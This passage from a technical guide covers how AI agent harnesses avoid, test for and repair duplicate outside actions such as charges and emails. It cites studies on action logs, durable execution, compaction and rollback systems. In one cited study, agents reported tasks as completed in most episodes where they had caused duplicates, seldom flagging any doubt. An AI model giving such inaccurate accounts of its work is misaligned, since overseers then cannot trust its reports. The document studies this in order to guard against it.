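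The key is an ordinary argument, so the harness would normally show it to the model and let the model fill it in. A team can prevent this by removing the field from the description the model receives and adding the saved key just before the call goes out. The team can also do this in an MCP server that sits between the harness and the real tools. Li ran the guard in such a server, so the same code worked with every harness. But the server receives only tool calls, so the gift-card problem returns unless the harness also sends a label for each intention.

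In agent commerce protocols, such as those from OpenAI and Google, one purchase may involve the agent's platform, a merchant and a payment company. Before relying on a protocol to handle retries safely, a team should check its current specification for whether the request that completes the purchase must include a key, who creates the key, how long the merchant keeps it and what happens if the basket has changed. The team should also find out whether the merchant sends the payment company the same key when it retries a charge. If it doesn't, the merchant can recognise the agent's repeated order and still charge the card twice by retrying the payment itself.

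## Resuming interrupted work without repeating finished steps

Saved keys help a restarted agent only if it can tell which actions it has already attempted. An agent can lose track when its process crashes, when it waits a day for a manager's approval, when its harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, or when another agent takes over the task. The harness therefore needs a record of attempted actions that survives all these interruptions.

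### The action log

The saved intentions described earlier can serve as this record if the harness adds a status to each one. For every action that changes an outside system, the harness goes through these steps:

1. Save the label, the complete request and the key, with the status "planned".
2. Change the status to "in progress", and wait until the database confirms the change.
3. Send the request.
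4. Save the result and change the status to "done", or to "refused" if the service clearly rejected the request.

After a restart, the harness reads this log before the model does anything. It skips actions marked "done" and gives the model their saved results. It can send a "planned" action if the action is still wanted. It has to treat the outcome of an "in progress" action as unknown and check the target system to find out what happened.

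Suppose the harness crashes while the renewal agent is charging a customer $1,200:

| Moment of the crash | Status in the log | What the payment service has done | What to do after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 finishes | No entry | Nothing | Let the model decide again |
| Between steps 1 and 2 | "Planned" | Nothing | Send the saved request |
| After step 2, before the request leaves | "In progress" | Nothing | Reconcile with the payment service |
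| After the request leaves, before the charge | "In progress" | Nothing yet, but it may still charge the card | Reconcile, and wait if necessary |
| After the charge, before step 4 finishes | "In progress" | Charged the card | Reconcile, then mark the action "done" |
| After step 4 | "Done" | Charged the card | Skip the action |

The log looks the same in all three "in progress" rows because no single write can update both the log and the payment service. The harness waits in step 2 because, if it sent the request before the database had saved the new status, a crash could leave a completed charge marked "planned", and the restarted harness would charge the customer again.

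Databases use a similar method called write-ahead logging. A database writes a description of each transaction to a log before it changes the data (*LogAct*, 2026). After a crash, it can repair the data from that log. An agent's log describes changes to somebody else's data, so the harness has to check that data as well as the log.

A "planned" action is safe to send only if the old process has really stopped. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, points out that a similar status does not prove that nothing will be sent, because a live process could still act on it. For instance, a server might freeze for two minutes, and a supervisor program might treat it as crashed and start a replacement. The replacement charges the card, then the first server resumes and sends its own request.

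If both requests carry the saved key, a service that honours keys will charge only once. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes failures in long-running coding work, recommends combining stable keys with leases. A lease is a claim on a task that expires unless the worker renews it. Leases alone can't prevent duplicate requests, because a process can freeze after checking its lease and before sending the request.

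*KedgeFlow* also has a rule for permissions. If a manager has approved one charge and its outcome is unknown, the approval counts as used. Otherwise, the agent could use it for a second charge while the first is still in progress.

### Reconciliation after a restart

*Nexus* (2026) tested the hardest kind of crash in the table, which happens after an action takes effect but before it is recorded. An agent worked through six stages and was killed just after an outside service had committed stage three. Each setup was run six times.

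| Setup | Stages repeated in six runs |
|---|---|
| No log | 18 |
| Log that pauses on an unknown result, followed by a retry that the caller requests | 6 |
| Log with the step declared reconcilable, but a service that ignores keys | 6 |
| Log, with a service that honours keys | 0 |

The agent repeated all three finished stages in every run without a log, but at most stage three with one. In the second setup, the agent correctly stopped because of the log, but the caller then accepted the uncertainty and told it to retry. In the third, somebody had declared that the step could be reconciled, so the software replayed it automatically even though the service could not recognise the repeat.

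The November 2026 preprint *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, by Song Xu, covers more kinds of interruption. Xu recorded 96 model responses, then replayed them on a single computer against a simulated system for alerts, tickets and cases. The study therefore tests the runtime (the software that executes the agent's actions), not a model's decisions after a fault. The full runtime combined authorisation checks, an action log, a target that honoured keys, reconciliation and tamper-evident records. Three simpler runtimes had no action log and no protection against repeats.

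In 200 trials with a crash after the action took effect or a replayed request, the full runtime repeated no effects, while each simpler runtime repeated them in 117 trials. The figure of 117 depends on the mix of operations. Xu counted a repeated ticket update even if it left the values unchanged, so some of these repeats would have done no harm. In a later test with lost or delayed responses, the simpler runtimes always repeated alerts and ticket updates but never repeated case changes, because the target checked the case's previous state.

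Xu then removed parts of the full runtime. Without reconciliation, it still caused no duplicates but left the outcome unresolved in all 100 trials with a crash after the effect, as with the lost responses described earlier. Without the action log and the protections built on it, the runtime again caused no duplicates, because the target still recognised keys. However, none of the 170 effects that Xu checked had a completion record, and the runtime recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version.

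A crash could harm a customer even without a duplicate charge. Suppose the renewal agent crashes after charging the card. The payment service would reject a second charge, but the runtime has no record that the first one succeeded, so it can't extend the subscription the customer has paid for. If the runtime instead treats every charge without a recorded result as successful, it will give free renewals to customers whose charges were never sent.

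The figure of 100 out of 100 is partly due to Xu's runtime being designed to report unfinished actions as ambiguous instead of resending them. Resending a request with its original key could often reveal the outcome through the service's stored response.

The record-keeping made the full runtime much slower. Its throughput was about one-seventh that of the simplest runtime: 3.0 versus 20.6 operations per second on Windows, and 41.9 versus 318.8 on Linux. On Windows, the median latency rose by about 91 milliseconds, which matters little to an agent that waits seconds for each model response, but the slowest 5% of actions took over a second longer. Xu did not measure how much each part slowed the runtime, so an action log without tamper-evident records may be considerably faster.

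The full runtime also did not mark an action as complete when it couldn't save the evidence. Under these faults, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. A team should decide in advance whether it would rather stop in such cases or continue with an incomplete audit trail.

### Replaying a workflow from its log

Durable execution builds this kind of record into the software that runs a workflow. Temporal, Restate and AWS offer it. The developer divides the workflow into steps, and the runtime logs the result of each one. After a crash, the runtime reruns the workflow's code from the beginning. When it reaches a finished step, it returns the logged result instead of running the step again.

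Suppose a renewal workflow has four steps:

1. Ask the model whether the renewal is due.
2. Charge the card.
3. Extend the subscription.
4. Email the receipt.

If the process crashes during step 3, the replay reads the model's answer and the charge's receipt number from the log. It then reaches step 3, which may already have taken effect.

Replay works only if the code follows the same path each time. Ordinary code usually does, but a language model may give a different answer to the same prompt and send the workflow down another path. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore recommends logging every model output and every tool response. During replay, the model then generates new responses only after the log ends.

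An agent that resumes from a log can recover only what was recorded before the interruption. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime that stores its decisions before it starts any model or tool call, so it can rebuild the conversation and continue after being killed at any point. But if the process dies while a tool is charging a card, the rebuilt conversation contains the tool call without its outcome. Diagrid's *Does durable execution guarantee exactly-once execution for AI agent tool calls?* similarly warns that a workflow resumed on Catalyst, the company's own durable runtime, may call a tool again, so developers still need idempotency keys or reconciliation.

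Code outside the steps runs again on every replay. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* warns that an idempotency key generated there will change. The developer should generate the key in a separate step and pass it to the step that sends the request. If a crash occurs before the runtime saves the key, the replay generates another one, which is harmless because no request has used the first.

### One email under AWS's settings

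AWS offers two settings for handling interrupted steps. Under at-least-once, the default, the runtime starts saving a record that the step has started, but runs the step without waiting for confirmation. If the step is interrupted, the runtime runs it again on replay. Under at-most-once, the runtime confirms that the record is saved before running the step. If it later finds a start record without a result, it raises a `StepInterrupted` error and doesn't run that attempt again.

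Both settings apply to each retry attempt, not to the whole workflow. If the developer has also set a retry strategy, `StepInterrupted` can trigger a new attempt that runs the step again.

The table shows what happens to a receipt sent through a mail service that doesn't accept keys, assuming one crash and no other faults.

| Moment of the crash | At-least-once | At-most-once, with retries | At-most-once, without retries |
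|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step starts | One email | One email | One email |
| After the runtime saves the start, before the email goes out | One email | One email | No email, and an error |
| After the email goes out, before the runtime saves the result | Two emails | Two emails | One email, and an error |
| After the runtime saves the result | One email | One email | One email |

With retries turned on, at-most-once sends the customer as many emails as at-least-once. A developer who switches a charge to at-most-once but leaves retries on therefore gains little.

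AWS claims that at-most-once execution without retries guarantees that a step runs "exactly once end-to-end". In the second row, however, the customer gets no email, so the accurate term is "at most once".

In the last column, the workflow gets an error whether or not the email went out, so it has to treat `StepInterrupted` as an unclear failure and check the mail service's delivery log before sending the email from a new step. For a receipt, a team might reasonably accept the default and an occasional second copy. AWS recommends at-most-once for charges, text messages and other effects that a service cannot deduplicate.

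If the mail service accepts keys, the default setting with a saved key produces one email in all four rows. According to AWS, a duplicate-request error on a retry usually means the first attempt succeeded, and developers should treat the error as success. The "conflict" error for a request that is still running is an exception.

### Code that runs again after an approval

A pause for human approval can repeat an action without any crash. The LangGraph node below asks a manager to approve a renewal:

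```python
def renew(state):
    send_email(state["manager"], "Please approve a $1,200 renewal")
    if interrupt("Charge the customer?"):
        charge_card(state["customer"], 1200)
    return {}
```

When the code reaches `interrupt`, LangGraph saves the graph's state and stops. *Replayable Agents Need Checkpoints, Not Just Context* (2026), a post on a personal blog, cites LangGraph's documentation for the rule that a resumed workflow continues from its saved state, not from the exact line where it stopped. Once the manager approves, the node runs again from its first line, so the manager gets a second email before `interrupt` returns the answer and the agent charges the card.

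The developer can move the email to an earlier node so that LangGraph saves that step as finished before the pause. LangGraph can also save the results of functions marked as tasks and reuse them after a pause. The charge belongs after the `interrupt`, but with a second `interrupt` below it, the charge would run again after the second approval.

Other frameworks make different promises. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, compared what five frameworks' developers promise with what the software does, using scripted programs without a language model:

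| Framework | What its documentation promises | What Khan observed |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Reuses the results of completed tasks | Did so after a pause, but repeated recorded work after a forced kill |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Resumes without repeating completed work | Repeated completed methods that had effects |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeats the part of a step before the pause, so that part must be safe to repeat | Behaved as documented |

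A developer who moves a workflow from one framework to another may therefore introduce duplicates without getting an error or warning. Khan tested specific versions and did not measure how often these problems occur in real workflows.

Two processes can also pick up the same approval, for instance if a manager clicks Approve twice and two servers respond. In Khan's tests, several processes resumed one paused run at the same time, and in 36 of 40 conditions every process performed the approved action. The same problem occurred in all ten repetitions with processes on separate machines. Longer actions left more time for a second process to start the same action.

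Khan's remedy makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before it runs any part of the workflow. Only one process succeeds, and the others stop. Claiming the approval works like inserting an idempotency key before making a charge.

Restate sells a durable runtime that keeps an agent's progress in a journal. According to Restate's *Durable AI Loops*, a team can shut the agent down while it waits for an answer and restore it afterwards. Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* argues that the resume features of agent frameworks mostly recover completed work and leave the harder problems to developers. Restate has a commercial interest in that claim, but Khan's results give it some support. With any runtime, keys may expire or customers may cancel during a long pause, so the agent should check for both before it acts on the approval.

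### When a summary leaves out a finished action

Many harnesses shorten a long conversation by replacing it with a summary, a process called compaction. The harness keeps running, so there is no visible failure, but the summary may omit that the model has already sent an email.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could still finish long tasks after compaction. When a summary lost information or progress, agents often repeated work until they ran out of budget. Later compactions did more damage in search tasks, where the evidence exists only in the context, and less in coding tasks, where the repository preserves earlier progress.

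*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The agent kept its goal and progress because it could reread its files, but it lost rules that existed only in the context. On average, about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction and two in three after the tenth. An email to a customer leaves no file in the agent's workspace, so a record of it is probably as easy to lose as a rule.

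An agent rarely recovers a detail that was left out of a summary of its earlier work. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that a harness writes its summary before anyone knows what the agent will later need, and that each new summary builds on the last. If the first summary leaves out a payment, the second can't restore it.

Neither benchmark counts duplicate effects. The step-repetition category in MAST, a 2025 classification of failures in multi-agent systems, doesn't count them either, since it covers repeated steps whether or not they change anything outside the system. Based on this evidence, agents probably repeat actions after losing context, but it doesn't show how often they send duplicate emails or make duplicate charges.

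When one agent hands work to another, the second depends on the same kind of summary. *RECAP* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the new agent a summary of earlier work and tells it to "avoid duplicating work". The new agent can follow this instruction only for work it knows about. An agent's own account of its work is also unreliable. In Li's LIMBO study, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an effect.

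The harness should therefore keep the action log outside the conversation and put the relevant entries back into the context after every compaction or hand-over. It should save the log before the hand-over and mark which actions are in progress, so the new agent doesn't treat them as not started. It should also check each new action against the log in code, since a model may overlook an entry in its context.

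An agent can also deliberately discard its memory of an action. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a stuck agent return to an earlier point and try a different approach. It restores the conversation and workspace files. It reuses the logged model outputs and tool results from before that point, so it doesn't repeat those actions.

If an agent sends an email at step 12 and then goes back to step 8, Zhuang and colleagues' system can't unsend the email, and the restored conversation no longer includes it. The agent gets a note about the failed attempt, but it writes that note itself, mainly to record what it has learned, so the note may leave out the email. Zhuang and colleagues measured success on engineering tasks, not duplicate effects. A team that uses such a system with live services should leave the action log untouched when it rewinds everything else.

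### Changes interrupted halfway

An interruption can leave an action partly done. Agents often write a short program that makes several calls. If the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent receives only an error. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) found that agents rewrote the program and repeated the completed writes in 70.6% of such cases. The pilot study was small, and repeating a write is harmless if it is idempotent. Still, an ordinary error in the agent's code can cause this failure, even without a crash or lost reply. A harness can reduce the risk by logging each call inside the program as a separate action.

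Sah and colleagues tested partial changes in UndoBench with two commercial models and four workflows that each consist of several changes. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent recovered, among those it could complete without a fault:

| Method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, with the reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
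| Keys attached to each call | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local log without look-ups | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check before retrying | 77% | 25.89% | 75% |

When the interruption came before any change, every method worked about equally well because a plain retry was safe. When it came partway through, naive retry caused duplicates in 82.5% of all trials, and the rate was still 54% with checking first. Using a local log did no better than naive retry because the log could not show what the target had done, so that method fell back on retrying. As noted earlier, these services did not honour the keys.

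The 25.89% comes entirely from one of the four workflows. In a cloud deployment, the agent's check found that the new version of the service already existed, so it skipped the repeated deployment and switched the traffic over. This worked in all 80 trials. In the other three workflows, checking first never led to recovery:

- **Git release:** The interrupted command had left a lock file behind, and Git refused to continue while the file existed. The recovery method had no step for removing it.
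- **Storage copy:** The check looked for a finished object, but the interrupted upload was still in pieces that this query can't see. The method concluded that nothing was there and uploaded the object again, causing a duplicate in all 80 trials.
- **Database migration:** This is the case described earlier, in which the partly created table did not match its metadata.

Sah and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a permitted way to repair the state as well as a way to observe it. The Git case fits this conclusion best. In the storage case, the agent first needed a query that could find unfinished uploads.

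A team can prepare for these cases by splitting a change with several parts into small steps, each with its own log entry and check. For each step, the team should also decide what the agent may do with a half-finished result, such as continue an upload, remove a lock after confirming that its owner has stopped, or undo the first part. If no repair is safe, the agent should stop and give a person the log.

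## Testing for duplicates, finding them and undoing them

Before release, a team can test how its agent handles unclear failures by causing them on purpose. The team connects the agent to test copies of its services through a proxy, a small program that can drop a request, delay it, send it twice or hide the reply.

### A test procedure

1. Choose tasks that resemble the agent's real work and word them as users would. LIMBO's agents were more careful when the instructions asked for each action to happen exactly once.
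2. Log every committed effect in the test services' own databases, where the agent can't change the log. Count effects instead of requests, because a service that honours keys may receive two requests and act once.
3. Pick one write in each task and run the task once with each fault in the table below.
4. When the agent finishes, wait for any delayed requests to take effect, and only then count the effects.
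5. Score duplicates, omissions and unjustified retries separately.

| What the agent receives | What the proxy does, in separate runs | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Drops the request, or lets it through and hides the reply | Check, and resend only if the effect is missing |
| Timeout | Lets the request through 90 seconds later | Resend with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
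| Server error | Drops the request, or lets it through and hides the reply | Check, and resend only if the effect is missing |
| Timeout on a batch | Lets the first half through | Check, and send only the missing items |
| Success | Sends the request twice | Nothing more, if the first request carried a key |

Whether the proxy drops the request or hides the reply, the agent must receive the same response after the same delay in both tests of a pair. An agent that always resends will then pass only when the request was dropped, and an agent that never resends will pass only when the reply was hidden. A test with only one version of the fault would give one of these careless agents full marks.

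The two versions can stop matching if the agent's first request is invalid. In that case, Li returns the service's real error and saves the fault for the next valid request. Li also checked LIMBO with simple scripted agents before testing any models. As expected, a script that always resent the request caused duplicates only if the original had taken effect, and a script that reused its key never caused any. A team can run similar scripts to find mistakes in its own test.

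Liu and colleagues score the agent's decision separately from its effects, because an unjustified retry causes no duplicate if the proxy happened to drop the original call. A team can score the decision by having a program classify the agent's calls after each fault, for instance as a retry without a check, a retry with the same key, or a request for help.

An agent that never retries would have no duplicates and no unjustified retries, but many omissions. The rates should include only runs in which the fault occurred, since an agent that never attempts the write can't duplicate it. If a service without keys duplicates an action when a request is redelivered, the team should record that as a problem with the service, because the agent could not have prevented it.

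### Why a refunded charge still counts

Suppose the renewal agent charges a customer $1,200 twice, notices, and refunds one charge. The run passes a check of the final state because the subscription is active and only one charge remains. But the second charge may have pushed the customer over a credit limit, and the refund may take days to arrive.

Li avoids this error by counting each required effect in two ways. The number of times it occurred during the run is x, and the number of copies remaining at the end is ℓ. The renewal requires one charge. Here ℓ = 1, so the task succeeded, but x = 2, so the agent did not act exactly once. A test should report both numbers, because an agent that refunds its own duplicate does less harm than one that leaves it in place.

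### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a team runs 200 independent trials of an agent and finds no duplicates. If the agent's true duplicate rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. The team can therefore rule out rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be 1%. For n trials without a duplicate, the limit is approximately 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

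This calculation applies to each fault separately. If the team spreads 200 trials evenly over eight faults, each fault gets 25, and seeing no duplicates in those 25 rules out only duplicate rates above about 11% for that fault.

Repeated trials of the same task add less information than trials of new tasks. Li ran 868 episodes a second time with the same model, task and fault, and the two runs agreed on whether a duplicate occurred in 96% of cases. To account for this, Li replaces the number of trials n with an effective number:

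n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of trials per task, and ρ measures how similar the results within a task are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The table applies the formula to 200 trials without a duplicate, 20 for each of ten tasks.

| ρ | Effective number of trials | Highest duplicate rate the team can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 35 | 8% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

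The middle row is close to what happened in LIMBO. Li ran an average of 212 episodes per model on faults that a look-up can settle, and Claude Opus 5.5 caused no duplicates in them. The upper end of the 95% interval for its duplicate rate is still 9%, about the same as for 40 independent trials with no duplicates.

Adding tasks helps much more than repeating the same ones. If ρ is 0.25 and the team runs 100 tasks twice each, the 200 trials count as 160 independent trials, and finding no duplicates rules out duplicate rates above 1.9%. To compare two versions of an agent, the team should give both the same tasks and faults and look at the runs where their results differ.

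### Agents report success after causing duplicates

The agent's final report can't replace these counts. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% (95% interval 78–96%) of the 1,279 episodes that contained at least one duplicate. The report had a field for operations whose outcome the agent was unsure about. In 80% of these 1,279 episodes, the agent reported completion and left this field empty, so at most one report in five gave a reader any reason to check.

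Many of these reports were probably honest mistakes, since redelivery produces no error and a late commit can happen after the agent's last check. A more honest or careful model could report its doubts more often, but it can't report a duplicate it has no way to notice. A team therefore needs an alarm that doesn't rely on what the agent reports.

### Finding duplicates in production

If the harness saves each intended action before sending the request, the team can compare these records with the effects that the services report. This resembles reconciliation after a restart, but it covers every action, including those that appeared to succeed.

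The comparison is easiest if each effect carries the label of its intention, for example in the metadata of a charge. The team regularly copies the services' records into a table and searches for labels that occur more than once:

```sql
SELECT intention, COUNT(*) AS effects
FROM service_effects
GROUP BY intention
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

The table must include refunded charges and cancelled orders, or the search will miss duplicates that someone has already undone. The records should be the service's own, such as a payment company's list of charges or a mail company's delivery log, because a redelivered charge would appear only once in the harness's log of successful calls.

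The same comparison can find other problems:

| Mismatch | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One intention has two effects | A duplicate | Hold further attempts and start a repair |
| An intention marked "done" has no effect | A false success, or a delay in the service's records | Look again after the delay, then investigate the omission |
| An effect has no intention | A tool call that bypassed the harness, or a missing label | Find the caller before changing anything |

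The team should run the comparison after the waiting period for late commits, and repeat it daily for older actions in case a request took longer than expected.

Some services don't store a label, so the team has to match effects by details such as customer, amount and time. A customer who bought two identical gift cards will trigger a false alarm. A person should review these matches before anyone cancels an order.

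Labels also don't reveal a duplicate if the harness recorded one purpose as two intentions, for instance because two sub-agents each decided to send the same receipt. A second search for similar intentions close together in time can find some of these cases, and a person needs to review these too.

### Cancelling the right copy

Before repairing a duplicate, the team should stop further attempts and make sure no other copy of the action is still in progress. Otherwise, for example, a third charge may arrive after the team has refunded the second.

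The team then has to find out which copy later work depends on. In the earlier example of a late commit, the retry charged the card at 10:00:40, and the original request charged it again at 10:01:30. The agent found the first charge and extended the subscription because of it, so the team should keep that charge and refund the other. If the team followed a rule to "keep the original request", it would refund the wrong charge, and the billing system might then cancel the subscription for non-payment. If the duplicates are orders, the team should check which one has a shipment, an invoice or a support ticket attached.

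Undoing a duplicate is a new action and can itself happen twice, for instance if a partial refund request times out and the agent sends it again.

To prevent this, the harness should save the refund as a new intention with its own key. If it reuses the charge's key, the service might return the stored response for the charge or reject the request. If an engineer and a nightly program both find the same duplicate and each creates a random key, the customer can get two refunds. The team can avoid this by deriving a key such as "refund-extra/R-88" from the original intention, so that both use the same one.

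The engineer could also cancel the first order while the program cancels the second, leaving the customer with nothing. A database record that allows only one repair per duplicate prevents this, provided that the engineer and the program must each claim the record before cancelling anything.

How much a repair can achieve depends on the kind of effect:

| Kind of effect | Example | Repair | What remains |
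|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A second database row that nothing refers to | Delete the row | Nothing, if nobody used it |
| Compensable | A second charge | Refund it | Two entries on the statement, and possibly a fee |
| | A second hotel booking | Cancel it | A cancellation fee, at some hotels |
| Irreversible | A second email | None | Both messages |

Correcting a duplicate email means sending a third message. This is worthwhile if the duplicate could cause harm, for instance if a customer might pay the same invoice twice, but not if it is just a second copy of a newsletter.

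### Sagas

A duplicate may have triggered further actions that the team also needs to undo. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes how a database can organise this kind of repair. Long transactions hold on to database resources and delay shorter ones, so the paper proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either all the transactions in the saga complete or compensating transactions make up for those that did.

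For example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car. A saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. This doesn't restore the exact earlier state, because the hotel may charge a fee, and other customers may have seen the room as taken in the meantime.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language-model agents by pairing each operation with a compensating one. This helps when a later step fails, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty after a timeout. If the hotel's reply never arrives, the agent still has to find out whether the booking was made before deciding whether to cancel it.

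### Atomix and Cordon

A saga also can't unsend an email, so some newer systems delay irreversible actions until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines such delays with compensation. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that states what the tool affects and whether those effects can be undone.

In the holiday example, Atomix books the flight, hotel and car immediately, because the agent can cancel them and needs the real confirmations. It holds back the confirmation email and reports to the agent only that the email is queued. Atomix sends the email once every step has finished and no earlier work on the same bookings is outstanding. If a step fails, Atomix cancels the bookings in reverse order and discards the email. The program that coordinates the agents determines when earlier work has finished, but it has no access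 to the airline's internal systems, so earlier work could still commit there late.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and holds every outside action in a queue called an outbox. When the task is ready, Cordon checks it as a whole, then either applies the changes and releases the queued actions or discards both. But an agent that needs a hotel's confirmation number for its next step can't get one while the booking is in the outbox.

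| Effect | Atomix | Cordon |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a local file | Holds it back, or makes it and restores the old version if the task fails | Makes it in a separate copy, which it discards if the task fails |
| Refundable booking | Makes it immediately and cancels it if the task fails | Holds it until the whole task passes its checks |
| Email not yet sent | Holds it until the task succeeds | Holds it until the whole task passes its checks |
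| Email already sent | Can't recall it | Can't recall it, but records it for audit or compensation |
| Action through a tool outside its control | Can't delay or undo it | Blocks it if possible, or records that it can't undo it |

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether Atomix held back emails from tasks that failed or became invalid. Atomix sent none of 500 such emails, while a saga sent 400 and a method that restored a checkpoint and retried sent 200. The two-sided 95% interval for Atomix's true rate of sending these emails extends up to 0.74%. Atomix still sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent none of the unwanted ones, but they required more code for each tool.

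The results for recovery are less clear. On retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, with a fault in 30% of tool calls, GPT-4.1 finished cleanly in 57% of runs with Atomix, 53% with restoring a checkpoint, and 7% or less with the other methods. With 30 runs each, the difference between Atomix and restoring a checkpoint could easily be due to chance.

Atomix had no advantage on these tasks for redelivery alone. With 10% of calls delivered twice, 67% of runs finished cleanly with Atomix and 73% with no protection, again with only 30 runs each. But in a synthetic test with 30% of calls delivered twice, the rates were 100% for Atomix and 12% to 18% for the other methods. The retail tasks may contain few calls that do harm when repeated. The synthetic test shows that Atomix can suppress copies, but not how much this would help in ordinary work.

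Atomix also depends on its adapters being right. When the researchers gave some tools the wrong effect class, irreversible actions escaped in 17 of 200 trials. Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense, either. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid actions, and none after the researchers added their own check. So two emails with different keys would probably both go out unless the team added a check for duplicates.

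In a small crash test of its records, Atomix caused no duplicates in 200 trials. But in all 100 trials where the crash came before the action ran, the action never happened, a failure that counting only duplicates would have missed.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that would break a policy, such as by leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test, the agent could continue after Cordon undid a failed step in all 15 trials, compared with 12 of 15 using Git's reset and clean commands. With every risky action approved during testing, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

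These results show that an outbox can stop an unwanted action before it is sent, but they don't measure duplicates. While actions wait in the outbox, a team could compare them with recorded intentions and drop any extra copies.

Holding actions back in an outbox doesn't replace idempotency keys, because the reply can still get lost when the outbox releases an action. If Cordon crashes after sending an email, it resends the email only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Without that evidence, it leaves the case for audit or compensation. This is the same logic as RetryBench's retry rule.

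*Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a related design for agents that work with data. The design treats each round of exploring, executing and checking as one transaction and forwards only the updates that pass the check. This can keep a faulty result out of later steps, but it doesn't make an email sent during the round any easier to recall.

### Who pays for a duplicate purchase

In the United States, a customer can normally dispute the extra charge as a billing error if the merchant charged twice for one order. If the agent ordered twice, each charge matches an order, and many retailers' terms make customers responsible for orders placed through their accounts, so the customer may have to rely on the retailer's return policy and pay for return shipping. For debit cards and bank transfers, the federal Regulation E generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the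 person who made it access to the account and hasn't told the bank that this permission has ended. It is unclear how that applies to a software agent. For credit cards, the Fair Credit Billing Act lets consumers dispute billing errors in writing within 60 days of the statement, but a second order that the merchant delivered as requested may not qualify. Both laws mainly protect consumers, so a company whose agent orders twice usually depends on its contract with the seller.
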